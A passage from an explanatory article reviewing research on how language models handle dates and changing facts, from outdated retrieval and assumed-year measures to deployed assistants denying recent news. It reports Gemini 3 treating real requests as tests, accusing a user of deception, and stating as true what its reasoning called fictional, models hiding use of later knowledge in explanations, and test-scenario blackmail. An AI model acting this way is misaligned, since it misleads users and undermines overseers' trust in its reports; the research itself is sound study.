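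The results on correction are clearer. The researchers gave each model a Wikipedia passage containing either the recorded answer or a similar substitute, and counted how often the model switched from a different answer to the one in the passage. Llama 2 switched in 78 percent of cases for static facts but 61 percent for facts that change over time. The figures were 71 and 52 percent for Mistral, and 61 and 45 percent for Qwen2. Changing facts were therefore harder to correct with supplied text, even though they most need correcting.

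It isn't certain that conflict is the cause. How often editors had changed a fact predicted resistance better than its popularity did, but the relationship was modest. Semantic entropy was essentially unrelated to whether Llama 2 accepted the passage. For temporal facts, the models also gave the passage's answer a lower probability to begin with, so the passage had to raise it further. Without a passage, the models gave the recorded answer at most 13 percent of the time, so most of the static facts that passages overrode so easily were probably ones the models had never learned well.

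In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for where inside a model such conflicts arise. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of these people, they added a second biography that contradicted the first on one point, such as the person's university. They trained four small models on all the biographies, and separate copies of the models on a version without the contradictions.

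A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can decode each layer to see which answer is most probable at that point. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies became steadily more certain up to about layer 40. After that, the copy without contradictions kept growing more certain, while the other became less certain as the competing answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern in their final layers.

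Pham and colleagues then tried to switch the answer by amplifying the attention heads that most favored the alternative. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of the text to another. This worked in 84 to 99 percent of cases for the invented people, but in only 48 to 78 percent for real-world facts from DynamicQA. They found no set of heads that handles conflicts in general. They tentatively suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. This would explain why small changes in wording can change the answer.

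In this experiment, the biographies disagreed with each other, and the real-world alternatives were substitutes that the researchers had trained into the models. Neither kind of contradiction was between versions from different years. It is less clear how dates affect which answer a model gives. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) identifies internal components that matter for recalling the right version and describes time as a set of continuous anchors inside the model. It also notes that earlier attempts to steer models toward a given period by changing their internal activity had mixed results.

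### When the supplied document is the outdated one

Retrieval adds search results to a model's prompt. DynamicQA suggests that a model may still give an outdated answer when the retrieved document is correct. Retrieval can also cause the opposite error, in which an outdated document leads a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Ahmed and colleagues measured this second error. They first asked each question without a document and kept only those the model answered correctly. They then asked again with a short statement of the superseded guidance, including its year. With a neutral heading and no instruction to trust the document, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 30 percent of its correct answers and Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 37 percent. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned, the rates rose to 66 and 75 percent. These figures come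 from only about fifty questions per model.

Larger models were no less likely to abandon correct answers. With the instruction, Llama 3.1 70B abandoned 91 percent of its correct medical answers. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct answers, although it had done well without documents. That test probably included the instruction too, in which case the result partly reflects the model following the prompt. Losses were smallest on software questions, at 17 to 35 percent.

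The same models followed current documents 97 to 100 percent of the time, far more often than models did in DynamicQA. Model size can't explain the difference, because both experiments included models of seven or eight billion parameters. The form of the text is a more likely reason. Ahmed and colleagues supplied a direct recommendation, while Marjanović and colleagues supplied an encyclopedia passage, often with one name swapped for another. In the lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025), one of the DynamicQA researchers, reports that artificial test passages exaggerate how often models fail to follow a document. Models failed to do so less often when the documents came from real searches, and they made more use of direct sources.

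The possible errors depend on what the model has stored and what the search returns. The cases below are for the football team in 2026, when C is the coach.

| Model's own answer | Document names | The user gets a stale answer if the model |
|---|---|---|
| B (outdated) | C (current) | Keeps its own answer |
| C (current) | B (outdated) | Follows the document |
| B (outdated) | B (outdated) | Does either |

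A model with an early cutoff is mostly prone to the error in the first row. As models learn more recent facts and follow documents more readily, the error in the second row probably becomes the more important one. How often the second error occurs in ordinary use depends on how often searches return outdated pages. These experiments don't measure that, because the researchers supplied an outdated document every time.

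Dating a document does little to stop models from giving outdated answers. Ahmed and colleagues selected 50 reversals and showed four models the same old document twice, once with an evaluation date when the guidance still applied and once with a date after it had lapsed. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also said when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. The large models could apply an expiry date but seldom inferred from a document's year that it might have expired. A document's age alone doesn't show that it has expired, because much old guidance remains valid.

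Searching more widely doesn't necessarily help. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of medical search tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidelines from 80 to 85 percent, and the other lowered it to 77 percent. In one case they examined, the tools found the correct guideline, but a web search added documents that contradicted it, and the model answered incorrectly.

Search software can instead rank newer documents higher. When Ahmed and colleagues did this, the share of correct answers overturned by stale documents fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, as long as the dates were accurate. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could put the outdated document first. The method also assumes that the user wants the current answer, so the newest page may be the wrong one for a question about who coached the team in 2018.

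## Experiments on what year a model takes it to be

Llama 2's answers fit 2019 best. This could be because the model took the year to be 2019, or because it learned its newest facts too weakly to recall them. Telling these explanations apart requires a measure of what year the model takes it to be that doesn't depend on who holds an office. Van Adrichem and colleagues devised two, one based on grammar and one on asking the model directly.

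### Two measures of the current year

The associative year comes from verb tense. The researchers gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and recorded the probabilities of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past tense, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. They repeated this for every year in a range, such as 1950 to 2050. The associative year is the first one for which

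p(was) + p(were) < p(is) + p(are) + p(will).

Suppose a model gives the past forms a total probability of 0.70 and the others 0.25 after "In 2022 there", but 0.40 and 0.55 after "In 2023 there". If the past forms are also more probable than the others for every earlier year, the model's associative year is 2023.

The declarative year is the year a model states when asked. The researchers wrote ten prompts for assistants, including "As of today, what is the year?", and ten unfinished sentences, such as "Today, the year is", for base models, which have had only pre-training. They took the model's most probable response to each prompt, averaged the ten years and rounded the result. If the ten responses differ widely, the model has no settled answer.

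### Verb tense follows the pre-training data

Across 13 base models, the associative year was about ten months from the training data cutoff on average. It matched the cutoff year for four models and was off by one year for seven and two years for two. Eight of the nine wrong years were too early. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to nine months, but gave January 2029 for OLMo 2 7B, five years after its data ended. Perplexity-based estimates were 2.7 years from the cutoff on average.

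OLMo 2 also shows that the associative year comes from the training data. Its developers trained it first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more selective one. Between these stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the one-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the seven-billion-parameter one.

Van Adrichem and colleagues then counted how often each year occurred with each tense in samples of the training text. Counts of the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Counts of years and verbs anywhere in the same sentence implied 2017 and 2023. The year implied by word counts therefore shifts in the same direction as the model's and ends at nearly the same year, although the counts contain no information about today's date.

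### The stated year settles during fine-tuning

After pre-training, OLMo 2 did not consistently give any one year as the current year. The smaller model's declarative year was 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts, and the larger model's was 2016. Both models gave these years a probability of only about 6 percent. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), both models answered every prompt with 2023, with probabilities of 50 to 60 percent. Later training stages barely changed this.

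SFT could have this effect by teaching a model to answer questions, or by showing it conversations that mention a particular year. To separate these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on altered versions of its example conversations. In one version, they deleted every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 percent of the data. The resulting model consistently stated 2021, but with a probability of 19 percent. A control model fine-tuned on unaltered data stated 2023, with a probability of 48 percent.

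In eight other versions, the researchers kept all the examples but shifted every year by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. Each model's declarative year moved with the data, to within one year of the target. The model trained on data shifted forward 200 years gave the year as 2223. Learning to answer questions therefore made the stated year consistent, and the dates in the examples largely determined which year the model stated. A developer who reuses old example conversations will probably get a model that states an old year, unless the prompt supplies the date.

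### Different pathways inside the model

To find out how OLMo 2 7B chooses a tense, the researchers swapped one component of its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, between prompts. For example, as the model processed a sentence about 1960, they could replace that component with its value from a sentence about 2050. If the component indicates whether a year is past, the swap should change "was" to "is" or "will". They found a component that worked this way at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. When they swapped a random component instead, the model produced the expected tense only in the 14 percent of cases where both years called for the same tense.

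They also switched off a few layers at a time at a single position in the text and measured how much the prediction changed. For verb tense, the year mattered most in the early layers and the final word mattered most in the later ones. For the stated year, the important positions depended on the wording of the question. Often the first token mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models attend heavily to the first token of any text.

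Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the two years rely on different mechanisms. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since a tense prompt gives the model a year to judge and a declarative prompt asks it to produce one. The swap also changed the year in the sentence, not the year the model takes to be the present, so it showed how the model classifies a year as past or future but not necessarily where it stores the current year.

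### Attempts to change the year

If a single stored year determined both measures, changing it should change both. The researchers first tried a system prompt that read "The current year is", followed by a target year from 1900 to 2250. They had fine-tuned one version of OLMo 2 1B with a similar line that gave the year as 2023. This version stated the exact target year for 94.6 percent of the 351 targets, compared with 50.7 percent for an ordinary fine-tuned version.

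The tense-implied year matched the target for only six of the 351 (1.7 percent). It always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so those six matches came from targets in or near that range.

They repeated the test on nine newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, without any special fine-tuning.

| Model | Stated year matched target | Tense-implied year matched target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
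| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

These results are less clear-cut than those for OLMo 2. In two models the tense-implied year matched the target more often than the stated year did, and in the largest Qwen model it matched more than half the time. Both columns count only exact matches, so a model whose tense-implied year moved most of the way to the target scores the same as one whose year didn't move. The stated year is also an average over ten prompts, so one odd response can make it miss the target. Still, the table shows that a model can state the year in its prompt with perfect accuracy but choose tenses as if it were another year.

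Fine-tuning on shifted dates worked better on tense, but only when the dates moved forward. When the researchers shifted them to 2029, 2041 and 2058, the tense-implied years were 2029, 2040 and 2050. When they shifted them back to 1988, 2005, 2008 or 2017, the tense-implied year was 2020 each time. The shift to 2223 also failed. Forward shifts may have worked better because pre-training text contains many past-tense sentences about 2005 but very few sentences of any kind about 2041. Even the 2041 and 2058 models were only partly successful, because their choice of tense across every year from 1900 to 2250 fit their targets worse than that of models given the target year in a prompt.

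The last method was weight editing, which makes a small, calculated change to selected parameters so that a model completes certain phrases differently. One edit changed the completion of "The current year is". It moved the stated year exactly to each of the eight targets but left the tense-implied year between 2020 and 2023. Another edit changed the tenses that follow particular years. It brought the tense-implied year within six years of every target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

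### Is verb tense a belief about the present?

Van Adrichem and colleagues describe the two measures as two notions of the current year, but verb tense could be a habit of language. A model that has read "In 1960 there was" many times can continue the phrase correctly without comparing 1960 with the present, and the word counts suggest that such habits are enough to produce an associative year near the cutoff. The component that controls tense also responds to numbers that aren't years. When the researchers took its value from a number in an arithmetic problem, such as 1789, the swap still worked more than 90 percent of the time in several early layers. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports that models form a subjective reference point in time, and likewise found that this pattern corresponds to structure already present in human language.

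Another test used events instead of years. If a model chose tense by comparing an event's date with the present, one with a 2023 cutoff should prefer the past tense after "During the FIFA World Cup in South Africa, there" and the present or future after a phrase about the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. Four versions of OLMo 2 always favored the past tense, even for future events. This is evidence against the models having a general sense of the present, although "during" may itself favor the past tense, and the models may not have recalled when every event took place.

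The failed updates still matter even if habit explains them. If a prompt sets the year to 1988, a model that continues "In 2005 there" with "was" is not applying that date consistently.

The researchers also tried to infer what year the models took it to be from their factual answers. They asked about 18 recurring facts, such as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, wording each question three ways. Base versions of OLMo 2 gave the answer that was current at the cutoff 4 percent of the time and an older one 81 percent of the time. The fine-tuned versions refused 54 percent of the questions, and 25 percent of their responses were current. The answers did not point to any single year. The base models' tenses implied 2023 or 2024, even though most of their factual answers were out of date.

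### What a date in the prompt does to factual answers

Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether changing either year affects a model's factual answers. If models recall facts in much the same way as they choose tense, a date in the system prompt may correct the year a model states without updating its outdated answers.

In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) directly tested how a date affects models' factual answers. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 and abolished its districts, which changed the correct province for thousands of local areas called wards. At least 20 of the 67 models had learned about the reform, meaning they usually named the new province when the question mentioned it. Without that hint, 14 of the 20 gave the old province by default and named the new one alone for at most 11 percent of the wards whose province had a new name.

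The researchers then added the date in different places. With reasoning turned off, so that the models answered without working through intermediate steps, a system prompt containing the current date had little effect on most of them. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of the wards. Starting the question with "as of" and the month and year worked better for all eight models tested both ways. GPT-6's rate of old answers was 74 percentage points lower than with the date in the system prompt. With reasoning on, putting the date in the question eliminated purely old answers in seven of eight models. GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave only the old province for 70 to 78 percent of the wards when the date was in the system prompt.

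Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may establish the current date, while a date in the question specifies the period the answer should describe. This would explain why a model given the current date can still answer from the old map. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that adding "as of year 2022" to the questions improved Llama 2's answers.

However, a date in the system prompt sometimes affects the answers. Without a date, Claude Opus 5.5 named the old province alone for 6 percent of wards in one set. It did so for at least 80 percent when the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, before the reform.

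Some of the old answers may also be reasonable, because a question that names an abolished district can sound like a question about the old map. When Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their post-reform names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first 85 to 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82 percent of the names that had also existed before the reform. Adding a date led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, to wrongly place some unaffected wards in neighboring provinces.

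Models with access to the current date did not always use it. Five of six models never called a tool that returned the date when reasoning was off and they had no instruction to call it. When the software supplied the tool's result anyway, 69 to 99 percent of the answers still gave only the old province.

Changing any part of a prompt can change a model's answers, so small effects of a date should be interpreted cautiously. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions whose answers don't depend on time and changed only the date in the system prompt, using dates throughout 2024. Accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by an average of 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 7.8 points on school mathematics. No date was consistently better, and for one model they tested, rewording the system prompt had about as large an effect.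 The gap between the best and worst dates of a whole year is larger than the usual difference between two days, but a change of a few points is still weak evidence that a model has used the date. Most of the differences in the Vietnamese experiment are far larger, but a generic system prompt with no date also changed individual results there by up to 45 points, and most of the comparisons of where to put the date are based on single runs.

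### Instructing a model to use an earlier cutoff

Some researchers have tried to use prompts to make a model answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date. They want to test its forecasting on past events, and the test is invalid if the model recalls the outcome.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models that their memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that they must assume they had never learned anything later, however obvious it seemed. They wrote three sets of questions. The first contained direct questions about facts that had changed, such as who the US president was. The second covered the meanings of words, such as "TikTok" before the video service existed. The third covered the consequences of later events. For example, a model told that its memory ended in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020,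 because the pandemic that delayed them came after 2018.

DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o succeeded on about 82.5 percent of the direct questions, 70 percent of the word meanings and only 19.2 percent of the consequences. Two reasoning models did much better on the consequences, where DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70 percent and OpenAI's o3 on about 50 percent. For the direct questions and the consequences, Gao and colleagues offered two answers and counted any switch after the instruction as a success. A model that switched for another reason therefore got the same credit as one that reasoned from the earlier date.

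Having a model restate the limit before it answers seems to help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their cutoff in a short sentence and then recall relevant facts with their years. On the questions about consequences, with stricter scoring, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51 to 66 percent and Llama 3.3 70B's from 39 to 59 percent. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its rate to 25 percent, perhaps because it led the model to bring up later events. GPT-4o's initial 51 percent was far above the 14 to 20 percent that Gao and colleagues reported, so these rates depend heavily on the selection and format of the questions.

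Asai and colleagues also took 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly and asked whether each had ever occurred, with the cutoff set zero to nine years before the event. The basic instruction succeeded 67 percent of the time when the cutoff was in the year of the event and 75 percent when it was nine years earlier. The combined method succeeded 89 to 91 percent of the time at every distance. But the correct answer was always "no", so a model that had just become more likely to say "no" would also have scored higher.

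Forecasts provide a harder test because they can reveal knowledge that a model doesn't mention. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Without the instruction, models did much better on questions resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones. The instruction closed 48 percent of that gap.

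The later questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, whose outcomes came before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither could have seen. This supports the explanation that the remaining advantage came from remembered outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites similar work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, in which models often reproduced past economic figures almost exactly despite instructions not to use information from after a given date.

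The reasoning models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 against 0.064), even though they did better than ordinary models on the consequences in Gao and colleagues' test. When Li and colleagues asked for written reasoning, the gap remained, although 98.8 percent of the reasoning models' explanations mentioned nothing after the stated cutoff. A model can therefore use later information in its answer without mentioning it in its explanation.

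## Deployed assistants that misjudge the date or doubt recent events

Most of the experiments so far tested models on prompts that researchers wrote. In everyday use, the software around an assistant often supplies the date and can search the web. Assistants still get the year wrong, and some have denied major events that news organizations had already reported.

### Wrong answers about the year

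In late May 2025, a Reddit user asked Google, "Is it 2025?" AI Overviews, the feature that places a generated answer above Google's search results, gave the right day and month but the wrong year, 2024. Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025) reports a test that also produced the wrong year, although the question "What year is it?" returned the correct year without an AI Overview. Search Engine Land (2025) reproduced another answer, which stated both that it was 2025 and that it wasn't.

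Google said it was working on an update, and by 30 May Android Authority was getting the right answer. TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) found that the fix worked most of the time. The correct answers referred to "the provided information", which made the writer suspect that Google had patched this one question by hand. Futurism (2025) noted that Google did not reveal the cause. Since the day and month were right, the system probably had the current date, and something else, such as an old web page or a pattern from training, may have overridden the year.

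A similar error appeared the following January. In *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, Landymore (2026) asked AI Overviews whether 2027 was next year. It answered that "2027 is two years away from the current year (2026)" and that next year was 2028. Another time, it gave the current year as 2025. Reddit users had been posting such answers for more than a week. The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began their answers with "No", but both corrected themselves within a few sentences. Google's Gemini 3 answered correctly.

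Claude made this mistake even though its answer gave the full, correct date, Thursday, 15 January 2026, and stated that next year would be 2027 straight after denying it. A model writes one token at a time, so Claude wrote "No" before it wrote out the comparison. It may have started with "No" because almost all its training text dated from before 2026, when that was the right answer to this question. This explanation is untested, but it fits van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that a model can state the year given in its prompt and still choose verb tenses as if it were another year.

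### Denials of recent news

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern Time that day, Wired asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the AI search service Perplexity, why this had happened. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and added that Maduro was still in power. It attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also rejected the premise and suggested that the user had seen "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude and Gemini handled the question correctly.

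Wired called such answers expected behavior because the ChatGPT model it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center, a journalism institute, put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers attribute the different answers to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searches take time and computing power, and assistants run them only when an automated system judges that a question needs one. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent fewer resources on the answer.

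The Tow Center's explanation is plausible, but one successful test doesn't establish it. By the time of that test, the news was two days older and OpenAI may have changed something. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus reports that the error was gone within a couple of hours of his learning about it, and he suspects a patch.

The lack of a search also doesn't explain why ChatGPT denied the event. A model whose training data ends in September 2024 has no evidence about January 2026, so ChatGPT should have said it didn't know. Perplexity's answer was better in one respect, because it dated its claim, describing Maduro as president "as of late 2025". That was true, but Perplexity used it to rebut a report about January 2026.

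Assistants have also denied events despite having access to accurate reports. On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Grok, the assistant on Elon Musk's social network X, told users that a video of the shooting was a "meme edit" and that Kirk was "fine and active as ever". According to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*, Grok acknowledged in one reply that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, but treated the confirmation as satire. Grok later accepted that Kirk was dead but then, Futurism reported, went back to claiming that he was alive. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) reported that the watchdog NewsGuard had recorded a similar error by Perplexity, whose X account stated a day after the killing that Kirk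 was "still alive".

These errors are harder to connect to a training cutoff. X was full of false claims about the shooting, and an assistant that draws on recent posts could repeat them regardless of what its model had learned. However, Grok also treated confirmed reports as satire, which resembles the reasoning that users later found in Gemini 3.

These cases show that the errors happen, including in current products from several companies, but not how often. People share screenshots of absurd answers and rarely post correct ones. Companies also fix well-known examples quickly, sometimes within hours, so others often can't reproduce them. Estimating a rate requires asking a fixed set of questions and counting both right and wrong answers.

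### Audits of news answers

In December 2024, BBC journalists audited four assistants' answers to questions about the news. Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both said Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon were still leading the British and Scottish governments. Sunak had left office in July 2024 and Sturgeon in March 2023.

The BBC then repeated the audit on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, and journalists rated 2,709 of them. Of the rated answers, 45 percent had at least one significant problem, most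 often with sourcing. Twenty percent had a significant problem with accuracy, and the rates for the four assistants ranged from 18 to 22 percent.

The EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems but does not count it separately. Its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), groups outdated information with invented details in the 20 percent of answers that had serious accuracy problems. Seriously outdated statements therefore affected at most a fifth of the answers, and probably far fewer. The share would also depend on the questions, and an audit with only questions about officeholders would presumably find more.

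Several of the examples concern people who had recently left office. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him, but between 28 and 30 May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's account of its own part in the audit, adds that an assistant named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the results from 2024 instead of those from May 2025.

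The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) separates outdated statements from errors of chronology, in which an assistant puts events in the wrong order or confuses past events with future ones. Gemini, for example, discussed Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility months after he had won. In June 2025, Copilot described two astronauts' return to Earth as a future event expected in February 2025, although they were already home.

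Some of these errors came from old sources, not from what the model had learned. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden hadn't joined yet, accurately summarizing the 2023 article it cited. In another answer, it said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The audit may have made such errors more likely because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which could favor an old article from the broadcaster's website over a new one from elsewhere. But in the case of the pope, the source ChatGPT cited contained the correct information, according to the toolkit.

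Assistants had some of the most trouble with facts that change within days. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Analysts at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, observed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one account. When a death toll rises every day, this mixes figures that were each correct when published. A training corpus with several versions of one page creates much the same problem, but here the conflicting versions are in the search results.

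The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in the first BBC audit. The EBU also cites NewsGuard's finding that assistants failed to respond to 31 percent of its news questions in August 2024 and to none a year later, after they had begun searching the web routinely. An assistant that once declined to answer questions about recent events for lack of information may now try to answer from whatever it finds online.

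Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent between the two audits, which is some sign of improvement. But with 362 answers in one audit and 237 in the other, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The first audit also used paid versions of some assistants. Both audits are now dated, because even the second tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since replaced both.

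### Reasoning that treats the present as fiction

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products let users read it, usually as a summary. This reasoning has revealed date disbelief, in which a model treats the true current date, or news from after its cutoff, as fictional, hypothetical or a test. The problem is often not visible in the final answers.

A user posted an early report, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), on Google's developer forum in April 2025. The post quotes the model's reasoning, which described some dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and explained them as probably the result of a wrong computer clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologized but still described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

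The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 the day before its public release on 18 November 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025), the model kept giving the year as 2024, rejected his evidence and suggested that he was trying to deceive it. It gave the correct year only after a Google search.

Search does not always correct these errors. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), a post in an AI newsletter, describes a conversation in which its writer asked the model to edit a nonfiction article. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. According to the reasoning summary, the model treated the article as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", partly because the date seemed to be in the future and the article mentioned GPT-5, which the model did not recognize as real.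 In another conversation, about recent news, the model's reasoning included the claim that Gemini 3 did not exist.

Another user published similar summaries in February 2026. When asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 searched and correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning treated the news articles it found as possible satire or part of an alternate reality because they were dated 2026 and referred to a second Trump term. When asked about the leading language models, it treated the names of newer models in the search results as speculation. In a third case, it concluded that the results were probably simulated and that someone was testing how it handled invented scenarios. It cited the current date in its prompt as further evidence.

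Here the model noticed the date in the prompt, which is supposed to prevent such mistakes, and took it as a sign that the situation was artificial. In Phan and Nguyen's experiment on Vietnamese provinces, many models instead answered as if the date they were given weren't there.

The user found that Gemini 3 nearly always reached a reasonable answer by treating the situation as hypothetical. Someone who read only the answer would see nothing wrong. The extra reasoning takes time and computation. A model that mistakes a real request for a test might also treat the consequences as unreal and cause harm, although these reports document no such harm. But a model did assert something it had called fictional in its reasoning, which raises a question about honesty as well as accuracy.

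Like the screenshots, these traces are a selective sample, because users published the ones that struck them as strange. Google also shows summaries of the reasoning rather than the full text, so phrases such as "purely fictional" may partly be the summarizer's wording. Still, separate users published similar traces over several months, so the behavior was probably not a one-off.

### Tracing date disbelief to fine-tuning data

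No model's training data describes events after its cutoff, but a 2026 experiment by Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team indicates that this gap isn't enough to cause date disbelief, in which a model finds later news implausible. The team measured the behavior with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. It was investigating why developers often fail to remove an unwanted behavior by filtering examples of it out of the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

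The researchers compared Gemini 3 Flash, which shows date disbelief after its usual SFT, with the open model Olmo 3, which does not show it after its own. The models differ in their pre-training, their SFT prompts and the responses they learn to imitate. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers paired 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data with responses from different sources, then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

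The fine-tuned model showed date disbelief when its training responses were written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model from the same family, but not when they came from Olmo's data. Responses from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, didn't produce date disbelief either, so the result does not depend on a peculiarity of the Olmo responses. The base model and prompts were identical in every case. The model therefore had equally little knowledge of 2026, and only the example responses determined whether it treated 2026 as unreal.

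The researchers next mixed the two kinds of response at random. Date disbelief rose smoothly as the proportion of Gemini responses increased. They then traced the effect to the prompts that mention dates, roughly 5 to 10 percent of the total.

| Prompts that mention dates | All other prompts | Date disbelief after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | Olmo responses | Present |
| Olmo responses | Gemini responses | Absent |
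| Deleted | Gemini responses | Almost as strong as without the deletion |

Swapping the responses to these few prompts was therefore enough to switch the behavior on or off, but deleting the prompts barely reduced it. The Google DeepMind researchers call this leakage. Date disbelief is consistent with how Gemini generally responds, so a model trained on the remaining responses still learns similar behavior. The researchers are unsure whether the model infers a whole character from those responses or just extends milder versions of the same behavior.

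A simple interpretation of the contrast between deletion and replacement is that Olmo's responses give the model examples of accepting a date and getting on with the task, while deletion only removes bad examples. Developers would therefore probably do better to rewrite the responses to prompts with dates than to filter them out. The team did not test this on Gemini's own SFT prompts, and its results are preliminary.

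No other group of prompts affected date disbelief more than its size would suggest. The experiment also studied blackmail, which Gemini models sometimes attempt in test scenarios, and found that it could come from many different parts of the Gemini data, including some well under 1 percent of the total. Date disbelief is thus a narrower problem than blackmail and may be easier to correct.

These findings agree with van Adrichem and colleagues' result that the dates in SFT examples largely determine which year OLMo 2 states as the current one. But they concern a different behavior, since a model can state an old year by default and still accept a correction. The experiment also doesn't establish that the problem is unique to Google. A reader who ran a quick test reported in a comment on the post that Google's open Gemma models showed date disbelief, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B.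 Because the experiment's 800 prompts all concerned documents from 2026, it can't measure how common the behavior is in ordinary use.

### What Anthropic tells its models about the date

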